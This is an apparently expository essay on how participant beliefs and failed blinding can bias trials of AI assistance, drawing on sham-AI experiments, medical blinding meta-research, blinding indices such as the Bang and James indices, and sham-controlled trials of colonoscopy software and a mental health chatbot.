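Believing that AI is helping may affect people's choices more than their performance. In Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking*, 27 people played a card game with a fake AI-controlled device that was supposed to sharpen their thinking. Most thought it had helped them, and they took greater risks.

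### Experiments from 2026

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and asked them to click on targets. Each student used it under three descriptions: as a normal mouse, as one with "predictive AI" that smoothed its movements, and as one whose AI responded to a biosensor under their other hand. The mouse never changed.

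The researchers chose this task because *Fitts' law* already describes it well. The time needed to hit a target is approximately a + b × log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Distant and narrow targets take longer. The logarithm measures a target's difficulty, and dividing it by the time taken gives *throughput* in bits per second. The researchers adjusted the width for how widely people's clicks scattered so that throughput also reflected accuracy.

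On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated their expected performance at 3.6 with the normal mouse and about 5.6 with each AI mouse. Throughput was almost the same under all three descriptions, at 5.54, 5.57 and 5.60 bits per second. Error rates and ratings of workload and usability did not differ reliably. In interviews, students still described the predictive AI mouse as "smoother" and "faster", and none suspected deception.

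*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary AI use because its 162 participants worked with real language models. The researchers used three GPT models and three Claude models, which newer ones have since replaced. A web page introduced each participant's model, sometimes as a better or worse one than it was. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that they were using GPT-5. Participants then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

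Before using the model, people who thought they had a better one rated its intelligence 0.66 standard deviations higher than people who thought they had a worse one. The gap narrowed with use but did not disappear. On the acronym task, people whose model was described as better than it was sent more and shorter messages, and their final answers stayed closer to the model's wording. People whose model was described as worse than it was collaborated more with it.

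The data from Morabito and colleagues don't quite establish their conclusion that the quality of the work depended only on the model's real capability. Using a model one tier better raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations. Describing the model one step more favorably, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). Those figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.39 per step, so the description could have had almost no effect or nearly as much as a real one-tier improvement. The measure of quality was also noisy. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (0.30), although the human raters agreed with one another no better.

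Two other experiments found effects on opinions but not on behaviour. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) had people choose between a powerful model and an energy-efficient one with a lower performance rating. Both were secretly the same model. Among the 173 people who saw energy labels, those who picked the efficient model were less satisfied, but their prompts were similar in number and length. Because people chose their own label, other differences between the two groups could explain the gap in satisfaction. The study also had little power to detect differences in prompting.

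*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested sham content instead of a sham tool. People judged how large an error a prediction was likely to contain, with no explanation, a written AI explanation, or a placebo explanation generated for a different case. They were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 45.8% with the placebo and 47.9% with the real one, and these differences were well within chance. Confidence rose clearly with the real explanation, while its rise with the placebo was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051).

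### Why the findings conflict

Kloft and colleagues report that a sham AI improved performance, while Kosch and colleagues and von Felten and colleagues report that it did not. Their results differ less than their conclusions do. The next table shows each change as a percentage of performance without the sham AI, and positive numbers mean better performance. The intervals are approximate and were calculated from the published averages and test statistics. Where the same people worked with and without the sham, each person is counted once.

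| Experiment | People analysed | Change with sham AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, adaptation to mistakes | 177 | +1% | −6% to 7% |
| Kosch and colleagues, webcam AI, first experiment | 162 | −4% | −11% to 2% |
| Kosch and colleagues, webcam AI, second experiment | 75 | +1% | −9% to 10% |
| Kloft and colleagues, response speed | 58 | +1% | −1% to 4% |
| von Felten and colleagues, biosensor mouse | 28 | +1% | −1% to 4% |

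Every row of the table is consistent with a true gain of 1%, and also with no gain. Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the researchers analysed their data. Kloft and colleagues reached a narrow interval by assuming that the label had the same effect on everyone. The word-puzzle experiments had more people, but still too few to reliably detect effects of several percent, because the share of puzzles solved varied so much.

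The results also depend partly on the type of outcome. Nearly all of these studies found that labels changed people's expectations or their ratings of the tool, but few found a change in performance. *Placebo and nocebo interventions impact perceived but not actual proprioceptive accuracy* found the same pattern without AI. In that study, 78 young people received sham electrical stimulation that supposedly made them better or worse at sensing the position of their elbow. It changed how accurate they thought they were, but not their actual accuracy. Expectancy is therefore much more likely to bias a trial that asks participants how much time AI saved them than one that times them.

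Belief can also affect performance more in some tasks than in others. Trying harder may not help someone who can't see the word in a set of scrambled letters. It helps more in sport, where a review cited by Kloft and colleagues found average effects of about 0.36 standard deviations for placebos and 0.37 for *nocebos*, inert treatments that people expect to harm them. Morabito and colleagues point out that belief can also affect accuracy when people must decide whether to accept an AI's advice. If the advice is good, people who trust it more will get more answers right.

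### From word puzzles to a day's work

The sham experiments are somewhat reassuring about short, closely controlled tasks, where belief alone seems to change performance by a few percent at most. But uplift trials often involve hours of work with an assistant that can do much of the task, and the effect of belief could differ there for several reasons.

An experiment with an inert system can measure only the effect of belief by itself, not the interaction between belief and a working AI, which could even have the opposite sign. *Anodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (TDCS) at Fp3–Fp2* describes a large double-blind experiment by Allaert and colleagues on brain stimulation. Real stimulation and positive expectations each improved accuracy on an eye-movement task on their own, but having both was no better than having neither. Adding a belief effect from a sham experiment to a technology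 effect from a blinded trial would have given the wrong combined effect in that case.

The sham AIs also had very limited functions. They supposedly adjusted the difficulty of a puzzle, the pace of a task or the movement of a mouse. Participants couldn't hand work over to them, copy their wrong answers or stop checking their output, which are the main ways trusting a chatbot could lower someone's score.

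Longer tasks could strengthen or weaken the effect of belief. A person matching letters makes a new decision every few seconds and has little opportunity to give up. Someone spending a day on a laboratory plan can abandon it, try a more difficult approach or stay late, so belief has more chances to affect the result. But people who use a real assistant for a day also learn what it can do. The ratings in Morabito and colleagues' experiment moved towards the models' real abilities after only three tasks, so initial expectations may matter less as a trial goes on.

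Expectations of AI have also changed over time. Kosch and colleagues published their experiments before ChatGPT came out, when few participants could have had much experience of a capable chatbot. Participants in a trial today have often used one for years. That could make them harder to mislead with a description, but it also gives control participants a clearer idea of what they are missing. Apart from Kosch and colleagues' first experiment, the sham-AI studies provide little evidence about how control participants react, because each person worked both with and without the supposed AI. They can't show how people behave after losing a tool they normally rely on.

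### What medicine has found about blinding patients

Medical researchers have many more trials to compare, including large numbers of blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatments. They often summarize the comparison as a *ratio of odds ratios*. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome, such as a relapse, with and without treatment, so a lower number means a more effective treatment. The ratio of odds ratios is the odds ratio from unblinded trials divided by the one from blinded trials, so a value below 1 means that unblinded trials reported larger benefits.

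Earlier reviews generally suggested that a lack of blinding exaggerates benefits. One, *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, covered 224 trials of oral health treatments. It found effects 0.19 standard deviations larger in trials that had not blinded both patients and assessors (95% interval 0.06 to 0.32).

*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), a study known as MetaBLIND, compared blinded and unblinded trials within 142 meta-analyses, each of which pooled trials on a single question. It separated the blinding of patients from the blinding of staff and assessors, which earlier work had often combined. The study found no evidence that estimated effects differed on average between trials that blinded patients and trials that did not. The ratio comparing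 unblinded with blinded trials was 0.91 (95% interval 0.61 to 1.34) when patients reported their own outcomes and 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) when blinded observers assessed them.

These intervals are too wide to show that blinding patients is unimportant. If blinded trials of a drug found an odds ratio of 0.80, the first result would be compatible with unblinded trials finding anything from 0.49 (a very large benefit) to 1.07 (a slight harm). Moustgaard and colleagues recommended that trials continue to use blinding.

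Later reviews have partly returned to the older view. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) combined 47 studies of blinding. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio for trials that had not blinded patients was 0.85 (interval 0.76 to 0.96). They rated this evidence as low-certainty because most of the studies had not adjusted for allocation concealment. Trials that don't blind patients may also conceal upcoming assignments less well, which can itself exaggerate benefits. For trials that had blinded neither patients nor care providers, the ratio was 0.90 overall and 0.94 among studies that reported adjusted results, and both intervals included 1. *Compelling evidence from meta epidemiological studies*, an overview of 41 studies, also concluded that a lack of patient blinding probably exaggerates some effects.

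The MetaBLIND result for blinded observers is the closest match to an AI trial in which participants know their arm and graders do not. But patients' effort affects many medical outcomes less than an author's effort affects a written plan or a computer program. The average ratio could also be close to 1 despite large errors in individual trials, if knowing the assignment inflated some results and shrank others. The results of unblinded trials would then be more spread out. Moustgaard and colleagues looked for that extra spread but had too little information to tell whether it was there.

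## How to check what participants know

Reviews such as MetaBLIND compare trials that reported blinding with trials that did not, but a trial can report blinding that did not work. Webster, Bishop and colleagues argue in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (2021) that a trial whose blinding failed may be little better than one that could have used blinding and didn't. Researchers can look for such failures with a *blinding check*, in which they ask people which condition they think applied and compare their answers with what chance would produce.

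Guesses are informative only where researchers hid something. In an open-label trial, researchers can ask participants about their expectations and reactions instead.

### Asking for a guess

Suppose 100 people get a real AI assistant and another 100 get a *sham assistant*, a control tool that looks like the real one but lacks the help being studied. Everyone knows they could have either. A thorough check would ask each person in private:

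1. Do you think you had the real assistant or the sham, or don't you know?
2. If you don't know, which would you pick if you had to?
3. How confident are you, from 0 to 10?
4. What made you think so?

Researchers disagree about whether to accept "don't know" as an answer. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) recommends leaving it out, because how often people choose it depends heavily on how staff ask. In the team's own trial of a heart procedure, 29% of patients at one hospital said they didn't know which treatment they had received, compared with 72% at another. But without that option, some people refuse to guess, and their answers are missing.

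The second question avoids both problems. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) reproduces the answers from a 1994 trial that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with a placebo. Among people who guessed straight away, 77% of those on a statin and 48% of those on the placebo guessed a statin. When the researchers pressed the people who had said "don't know", 48% of those on a statin and 44% of those on the placebo guessed a statin. Apparently, some of the people who guessed straight away had noticed something, while those who first said "don't know" had no idea which treatment they were on.

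Researchers need to plan in advance to ask participants how confident they are in their guess about which group they are in, because near-certainty is more likely than a hunch to change how hard someone works. *Psilocybin-assisted therapy for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder in a public healthcare setting* describes a trial that added confidence ratings partway through, so it has them for only some participants.

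The last question helps separate a leak from a lucky or reasonable inference. "It refused to discuss the procedure" describes a feature of the tool, while "my plan turned out well" describes the result. Researchers should sort these answers themselves, because people misjudge their own evidence. Petroff and colleagues asked patients whether their answer rested on definite information or an assumption, and some patients counted guesses as definite information.

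### When to ask

The timing of the question affects what a correct guess can mean:

| When researchers ask | What a correct guess could reflect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before people use the assistant | Clues in the recruitment, instructions or interface | Misses clues that appear during use, and may start people looking for them |
| Midway | The same clues, plus the assistant's speed, style and answers | May change how people work afterwards |
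| At the end, before people see their scores | All of these, plus a sense of how well the task went | Can't show when people formed their belief |

Petroff and colleagues advise asking participants to guess their treatment group late enough for a leak to have happened but before the treatment has had a noticeable effect. That is feasible for a drug that takes weeks to work, but an AI assistant can help with the first question someone types, so there may be no such interval. Asking before first use would still catch leaks from careless instructions or a visible model name, but it can't show whether the sham is convincing in use.

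Asking participants more than once which condition they think they are in can show whether they work it out over time. *How effective is your blinding?* (2018) proposes calculating a blinding index at several points in a trial. In the study reported in *Low-dose lysergic acid diethylamide alters subjective visual perception*, people took a placebo and two small doses of LSD in separate sessions. They correctly identified what they had taken 54% of the time when asked at the end of each session, compared with 33% expected by chance. When asked again at the end of the study, they were right 64% of the time, perhaps because they could now compare the sessions. Participants in an AI trial can make similar comparisons if everyone tries several assistants.

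Asking participants too often could make them suspicious, though Webster and colleagues cite one study in which asking six times did not give significantly different results from asking twice. Researchers worried about this could ask the midway question to only a randomly chosen half of each arm, then compare how the two halves work afterwards.

### Two indices from one table

Suppose the 200 people in the example answer as follows:

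| Guess | Had the real assistant | Had the sham |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 70 | 35 |
| Sham | 15 | 45 |
| Don't know | 15 | 20 |

The *Bang index*, which Heejung Bang and colleagues published in 2004, gives each arm its own number:

Bang = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ everyone in the arm

The index is (70 − 15) ÷ 100 = 0.55 for the real-assistant arm and (45 − 35) ÷ 100 = 0.10 for the sham arm. It runs from −1, when everyone guesses wrong, to 1, when everyone guesses right, and is 0 when right and wrong guesses are equally common. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues list two rules of thumb, which treat blinding as acceptable if the index is between −0.2 and 0.2 or, more loosely, between −0.3 and 0.3. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% intervals are about 0.40 to 0.70 for the real assistant and −0.07 to 0.27 for the sham. By either rule, people with the real assistant seem to have recognized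 it, while people with the sham were close to guessing at random.

The *James index*, from 1996, combines both arms into one number:

James = ½ × [1 + D + (1 − D) × K], where K = (O − E) ÷ E

D is the share of people who answered "don't know". O is the observed share of wrong guesses among people who guessed, and E is the share that would be wrong if guesses had nothing to do with the arm. (The original formula gives wrong guesses a weight of one half, but with two arms this cancels out of K.) For the table above:

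- D = 35 ÷ 200 = 0.175.
- Of the 165 people who guessed, 50 were wrong, so O = 50 ÷ 165 = 0.303.
- Of those 165 people, 105 guessed "real" and 60 guessed "sham", while 80 were in the sham arm and 85 in the real arm. If guesses were unrelated to the arm, E would be (105 × 80 + 60 × 85) ÷ 165² = 0.496.
- K = (0.303 − 0.496) ÷ 0.496 = −0.39.
- James = ½ × [1 + 0.175 + 0.825 × (−0.39)] = 0.43.

The James index runs from 0, when everyone guesses right, to 1, when everyone says "don't know". If everyone guesses at random, it is 0.5. *A New Approach to Assess Blinding for Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Treatment* treats blinding as failed if the whole 95% interval lies below 0.5. The interval here is about 0.36 to 0.49, so blinding narrowly failed by that rule.

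### What a pooled number leaves out

A reader who saw only the James index of 0.43 could not tell that the two arms had answered so differently. The index would also be 0.43 if each arm had 57 correct guesses, 25 wrong ones and 18 people who didn't know, but the Bang index would then be 0.32 in both arms. Comparing the arms helps to find the cause. If correct guesses are concentrated among people with the real assistant, it might have done something no sham could plausibly do, while if they are equally common in both arms, the instructions might have revealed the assignments.

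The James index also rises whenever more people say "don't know". Suppose half the people who made each guess in the example had said "don't know" instead. The remaining guesses would be just as accurate as before, but the James index would rise from 0.43 to 0.71 and the trial would appear well blinded. Staff could cause this by telling participants that it's fine not to know.

Uncertain answers affect the Bang index too. *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) describes a heart-procedure trial in which 11 patients in the treated arm guessed right, 2 guessed wrong and 17 were unsure. The Bang index is 0.30 for all 30 patients and 0.69 for only those who guessed. If the unsure patients had been made to choose, it could have been anywhere from −0.27 to 0.87. The paper recommends publishing the raw counts for each arm and each time participants are asked, so that readers can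 calculate whichever index they prefer.

The Bang index for a single arm can mislead because it is calculated as if people with no information would split evenly between the two guesses, and often they don't. In an acupuncture trial that Petroff and colleagues discuss, 33 of 44 patients who had real acupuncture thought it was real, and so did 36 of 45 who had the sham. The Bang indices were 0.50 and −0.60, which look alarming, but the two groups believed nearly the same thing. Patients in both groups were probably hopeful, which could hardly have biased the comparison.

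In the AI example, suppose that people with no information would pick the real assistant 80% of the time because they hope they have it. The 70 to 15 split in the real-assistant arm would then be roughly what we would expect from uninformed guesses, and the 35 to 45 split in the sham arm would show that many people had recognized the sham. That is the opposite of what the two Bang indices suggest. The counts can establish that beliefs differed between the arms, but not which assistant participants recognized. The reasons people gave for their guesses could help settle that.

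Petroff and colleagues therefore propose a simpler index, the difference between the arms in the share of guessers who say "real". In the example it is 70/85 − 35/80 = 0.39. A value of 0 means that the share was the same in both arms, whether high or low. The index also suits trials that put more people in one arm than the other, where guesses would not be expected to split evenly. It has no agreed cutoff, which may be an advantage. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* criticizes using a threshold on an index to declare a trial blinded or not, since a few changed answers can alter the verdict.

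Muñoz Laguna and colleagues include one trial that involved AI. Cardiologists reviewed initial readings of heart scans without knowing whether an AI or a human sonographer had produced them. When asked to guess which, they said they didn't know in about 43% of cases. The Bang indices were 0.07 for the AI's readings and 0.09 for the sonographers', and the simple index was 0.14. The cardiologists could tell the two apart slightly better than chance, but not well enough for their opinions of AI to influence their reviews much. A chatbot that talks with someone for hours would be much harder to disguise than a scan reading.

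### Correct guesses can come from good results

The main objection to blinding checks is that participants may guess their assignment from how well they did. Suppose, in a variation of the AI example, that nobody notices anything unusual about their tool. The task goes well for 60 people with the real assistant and 40 with the sham, and everyone guesses "real" if it went well and "sham" if it didn't. Sixty people in each arm would be right. The Bang index would be 0.20 in both arms. The James index would be 0.40, low enough to count as a blinding failure under the rule above, even though people could guess better than chance only because the assistant worked.

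The statistician Stephen Senn, whom Webster and colleagues quote, considered the point of a successful double-blind trial to be that "there should be unblinding through efficacy". A check on blinding should therefore not penalize treatments for being effective.

David Sackett, a pioneer of evidence-based medicine who called testing for blinding a "mug's game", made a related argument from a trial of two stroke-prevention drugs, aspirin and sulfinpyrazone. As Webster and colleagues recount it, the doctors had a hunch that sulfinpyrazone would work better, so they assumed that patients who were doing well were taking it. Aspirin was actually more effective. The doctors' guesses therefore reflected their theories about the drugs, and a blinding index calculated from those guesses would have been poor evidence of whether the blinding had held.

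The 2001 version of the CONSORT checklist included text on how researchers had assessed the success of blinding. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, explain that the CONSORT group removed that text because no empirical evidence supported the practice and the group doubted that such assessments were valid. They cite Sackett's commentary *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* (2007) in support.

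Webster and colleagues reply that CONSORT gave up too quickly. They argue that if doctors' hunches differed between the arms, they could have biased the trial even though they were wrong. This is right about beliefs that people form before the outcome occurs or before someone rates it, but not about beliefs that the outcome itself produced, which came too late to affect it.

It is useful to ask participants why they think they received the real treatment or the placebo. A patient might think "I have the real antidepressant because my mouth is dry" or "because I feel better". Dry mouth is a side effect, and it could raise the patient's hopes before the drug has helped. Feeling better may be the drug's benefit. *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research* likewise distinguishes "benign" unblinding, through a treatment's benefits, from "malicious" unblinding, through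 its side effects. It recommends measuring expectations and guesses throughout a trial.

Asking participants early which arm they think they are in also helps, because they can't infer it from results they haven't had yet. Analyzing each arm's guesses separately helps less, because leaks and good results can both produce correct guesses in both arms. If the two arms perform equally well but their guesses differ, success can't explain the difference.

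Webster and colleagues also cite a trial that seemed to show that vitamin C helped against colds. Many participants could identify their pills by taste, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had remained blinded. Webster and colleagues take this as proof that checks are worthwhile. But if vitamin C did help, the people it helped most would have had the best reason to guess correctly, and excluding them would remove some of the real benefit. Methods for adjusting results for participants' guesses have to account for this problem.

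The distinction between benign and malicious unblinding is too simple for AI trials. A participant who gets an excellent answer in the first ten minutes may conclude that they have the real assistant and then attempt a more ambitious plan. This unblinding is benign in the medical sense because it came from the assistant's quality, but it can still change the rest of the day's work. It is a problem for researchers who want to measure only the technology's effect, but not for those who want to know what happens when people use a good assistant and notice that it is good.

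The 2025 CONSORT checklist still has no item on testing for blinding. On its page about the checklist, the EQUATOR Network asks researchers who run a test to report it completely, along with its limitations, and says that testing before the trial starts can help prevent unblinding. An AI team could do this cheaply by letting 20 people try the sham and fixing whatever gives it away.

### What checks have found in medicine

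Few medical trials publish a blinding check. Webster and colleagues cite surveys in which 2% to 24% of trials reported one. The published checks may also be a biased sample, because researchers may be less willing to publish a check that went badly. The EQUATOR Network cites research that found unreported tests for unblinding in 4 of 10 trials and an unreported loss of blinding in 1 of 10.

Blinding can fail badly in trials of psychedelics, drugs such as psilocybin and LSD that strongly alter perception. Diana Orsini, Joshua Rosenblat and colleagues reviewed 112 randomized trials of psychedelics and related drugs, only 33 of which had assessed blinding (Giroday, 2026, *Psychedelics 'promising but not prime time,' say researchers*). Blinding failed for more than 90% of participants in trials of psilocybin, LSD and ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, and for up to 85% in trials of MDMA. The US Food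 and Drug Administration rejected MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder in 2024, partly because of blinding failure.

Researchers have tried giving control patients an active substance instead of an inert pill, with little success. *Effect of psilocybin therapy on suicidal ideation, attempts, and deaths* describes a trial that used a low dose of niacin, a vitamin, to hide who had received psilocybin. Staff guessed correctly for 28 of 29 participants. *Short-Term and Late-Term Effects of Psilocybin on Symptoms in Major Depression* reports a trial that also used niacin. A year later, 16 of 17 patients who had taken psilocybin guessed right, as did all 16 niacin patients who answered. Average confidence was at least 9 out of 10 in both groups. The staff who rated symptoms were supposed to be blinded, but they guessed right for 27 of 34 patients both on day 8 and after a year.

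How often blinding fails depends on the drug and the dose. In the low-dose LSD study, people recognized the 20-microgram dose well above chance, but at the end of each session they identified the 10-microgram dose only 38% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. *Comparative oral monotherapy of psilocybin, lysergic acid diethylamide, 3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine, ayahuasca, and escitalopram* reports that five of ten participants in an ayahuasca trial mistook the placebo for the drug, and that guesses in MDMA trials were 60% to 90% accurate. By analogy, a sham assistant may be able to stand in for a slightly weaker model but not for a much stronger one.

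Psychedelic trials are an extreme case of failed blinding, but probably not the only one. Vanderijst, Faillie and colleagues (2026) argue that participants in other kinds of trials also frequently guess their treatment, and that researchers outside the psychedelic field rarely check for this.

When nearly everyone has guessed correctly, researchers can treat the trial as open-label and compare it with other open-label trials. *Psychedelic Therapy vs Antidepressants for the Treatment of Depression* (2026) does this by comparing psychedelic therapy with antidepressants that patients knew they were taking. A review, *Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns*, reports that such a comparison found no statistically significant difference in depression outcomes. This result shows how a large advantage over a placebo can shrink when patients in both sets of trials know what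 they are taking. The review warns that it doesn't show the treatments are equally good, because the trials differed in their patients, the amount of therapy and much else.

### Questions for open-label AI trials

In an open-label trial, researchers can ask staff and graders to guess which arm each participant was in. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which participants knew their arm but the investigators, the analysts and nearly all the staff did not. The useful questions for participants are about how knowing their arm could have changed their work. There seems to be no standard questionnaire for AI trials, but researchers can draw on medicine and the sham-AI experiments for ideas about what to ask.

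*Expected benefit.* Before assignment, researchers can ask everyone what score they would expect with the AI and what score they would expect without it. After assignment, they can ask what score each person now expects. With invented numbers, the averages might be:

| | Expected with AI, before assignment | Expected without AI, before assignment | Expected in own arm, after assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
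| AI arm | 60 | 45 | 62 |
| Control arm | 60 | 45 | 40 |

Before assignment, participants expected AI to raise scores by 15 points. After assignment, the gap between the two groups' expected scores was 22 points, because learning their arm made the AI group 2 points more optimistic and the control group 5 points more pessimistic. Researchers who measured expectations only after assignment would find the 22-point gap but could not tell how much of it came from participants learning their arm. However, the sham-AI experiments showed that lower expectations don't necessarily lead to lower scores.

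Pain researchers also ask patients how credible a treatment seems, as *Blinding and sham control methods in trials* notes. In an AI trial, participants in both arms could rate how adequate their tools seem for the task. Control participants who think internet search is hopeless for it may not try very hard with the search.

Nearly everyone in an open-label trial will realize that it compares AI with no AI, so researchers learn more by asking participants which result they think the researchers hope for and which result they would like to see themselves. Researchers should ask after the work is finished but before they explain the study, since people who have heard the explanation may claim to have known all along. Participants who guessed that the researchers wanted AI to succeed didn't necessarily act on that guess. But if hardly anyone guessed it, a wish to please the researchers probably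 doesn't explain a large uplift.

Before participants learn their scores, researchers can ask them how hard they tried, because someone who knows they did badly may prefer to say they didn't try. Logs of active time are a second measure, but differences between the arms are ambiguous. If the AI group worked for four hours and the control group for six, the AI group may have tried less or the AI may have saved them time. Changes in effort within the control arm during the day are easier to interpret, for example if many people stop soon after their first setback. A comparison group that never hears about the AI would show whether that is normal for the task.

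*Psychedelic Safety and Clinical Outcomes Across Exposure Patterns* lists disappointment among control patients as one way unblinding can bias a trial. AI researchers could ask participants before assignment which arm they hope to join and how much they care, then ask afterwards how they feel about the arm they got. The earlier answer is especially valuable because the assignment can't have influenced it. Suppose that, in the control arm, people who had hoped for AI score 41 and people who had no preference score 47, while in the AI arm both groups score 60. The 6-point gap appears only in the control arm, as it would if disappointment lowered scores there, an effect called resentful demoralization.

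It isn't proof, because people who hope to get AI may also be those who usually rely on it and have less practice working without it. Asking how often they use AI in their normal work would help distinguish the two explanations. People who feel cheated may also be the least likely to fill in a questionnaire, so researchers should ask about disappointment immediately after assignment, before anyone leaves.

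## Sham assistants and masked comparisons of models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* claims that no placebo for a language model exists. Newman (2025) makes a similar point in *Not So Fast* about a trial of AI coding tools, writing that "there is no reasonable way of providing a 'placebo' coding assistant".

Both are right about trials that compare hours of work with a capable assistant against the same work without one. Participants will see at once that a control tool isn't the assistant if it gives no answers, and if its answers are poor, they will find out when they check them.

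The claim is too broad for other trials, though. Some AI tools never converse with anyone and only mark a spot on an image or supply a measurement, which a sham can imitate. Researchers can also give everyone a working assistant and hide which one it is. The main options are as follows:

| Design | What it can hide | What may give it away | What the difference between arms measures |
|---|---|---|---|
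| Same interface with the AI features off | Nothing about the AI, but it removes differences in layout | The missing AI | AI against no AI, with people aware of which they have |
| Inert system described as AI | That there is no AI | A lack of useful output | AI against the mere belief in having it |
| Assistant with irrelevant or degraded answers | That the help is fake | The answers | AI against bad help |
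| Older or weaker model | Which model people have | Quality, style and speed | The gain over the other model |
| Human help presented as AI | Who did the work | Delays and human habits | AI against human help |
| Balanced placebo design | Both what people have and what they lack | A mismatch between label and experience | Technology, belief and their interaction |

### Switching off the AI

Kelly and colleagues recommend the placeholder interface partly to keep researchers from giving the AI arm a better workspace as well as AI. If the AI arm has notes, search and chatbot side by side on one screen while the control arm switches between browser tabs, the layout could produce some of the uplift. They advise matching the two interfaces on available information and mental effort, and piloting both.

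*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial run inside a working medical record system. The researchers switched on an AI feature for some clinicians and left it off for others. The clinicians knew whether they had it, but their patients and the research assistants who later interviewed those patients did not.

Running the AI but hiding its output from physicians can also help to blind graders. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports an experiment in which physicians saw diagnostic suggestions in only some consultations. The AI generated suggestions for all of them, so the three graders of the diagnoses always received the same kind of file. If only the assisted cases had included suggestions, the graders could have identified the arm immediately.

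*Effectiveness of tele-rehabilitation using AI-guided exercise and pain neuroscience education for fibromyalgia* describes a planned trial in which control patients will use an app that looks identical to the real one and offers general advice. The sham app will lack the AI's live feedback on patients' movements and the structured lessons on pain that the other arm gets. It may hide the assignment from many patients, but because the arms differ in both the feedback and the lessons, the trial won't show how much of any benefit comes from the AI.

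Researchers can also hide the comparison instead of the tool. In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025), 456 people reframed a design problem either manually or with one of three kinds of AI help, and none of them knew that other conditions existed. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance* describes a planned trial in which some students will write with ChatGPT and others without it, and the researchers won't mention that there are two groups.

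Control participants who don't know that anyone else has AI can't resent its absence or try to beat it. Concealing the AI arm from them therefore removes much of the difference between a trial's control group and ordinary people working without AI. It doesn't change the expectations of the AI arm, whose participants know what they are using. Concealment requires few resources, but it depends on recruitment material that doesn't mention AI and on participants not discussing the study with each other. A rule against using chatbots could also make control participants suspicious.

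### The sham detection system in colonoscopy

The best-known sham-controlled trial of an AI tool tested software for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software analyzes the same video and raises an alert when it detects a possible growth. In *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 1,010 patients in China to an examination with such software or with a sham system. Only an observer could see the output, which appeared on a second monitor, and the observer reported the alerts to the doctor. Neither the doctor nor the patient knew which system was running.

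Doctors found at least one adenoma in 165 of 484 patients (34%) with the real system and in 132 of 478 (28%) with the sham (p = 0.030). The abstract reports no blinding check. Doctors could judge each alert within seconds by looking at the spot it marked, so some may have worked out which system they had. But the researchers randomized each patient separately, so a doctor had only the alerts from one examination to go on.

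The same group had already run an open trial, in which control patients had a routine colonoscopy. The review *Advancing Colorectal Cancer Screening* reports that, among 1,058 patients, doctors found adenomas in 29.1% of those examined with the software and 20.3% of those examined without it. This advantage of 8.8 percentage points fell by about a quarter, to 6.5, in the blinded trial, but the data don't show that the drop occurred because doctors no longer knew they had AI. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 10. Detection rates in the control arms also differed by 7 points, so the patients or the examinations were probably not alike, and hearing about alerts from an observer may be less useful than seeing them.

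The blinded result is still valuable because it shows an advantage over a control arm that also had an observer and a second monitor. The 23% increase in the sham-controlled trial is also in line with later work. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 trials with 38,986 patients and found, with moderate confidence, that three commercial systems raised detection rates by 15% to 26% relative to controls.

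Researchers still run such trials without a sham. *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*, a news report from August 2026, covers an open-label trial in people with an inherited risk of bowel cancer. The trial found no significant benefit from AI at expert centres, so an open-label design doesn't guarantee a result that favours AI.

### A chatbot as the control for a chatbot

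Conversation is harder to fake than an alert, but it has been tested in a double-blind trial. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that gave 160 adults one of two versions of Woebot, a mental health chatbot app, for two weeks. One version used a language model to write its replies, and the other followed fixed rules. Both had the same few features, and no participant had used Woebot before.

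Satisfaction was similar in the two arms, at 23.5 for the generative version and 24.0 for the rules-based one on a scale from 8 to 32. The generative version showed that it had understood a problem 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rules-based version. The trial was too small for firm comparisons of most outcomes.

Campellone and colleagues did check the blinding. In the generative arm, 66% of participants correctly identified their version, compared with 34% in the rules-based arm. If everyone had to choose one of the two versions, then 66% of participants in each arm thought they had the generative one, as would be expected if the blinding had worked perfectly. In that case, the higher percentage in the generative arm would not be evidence that participants had recognized their version.

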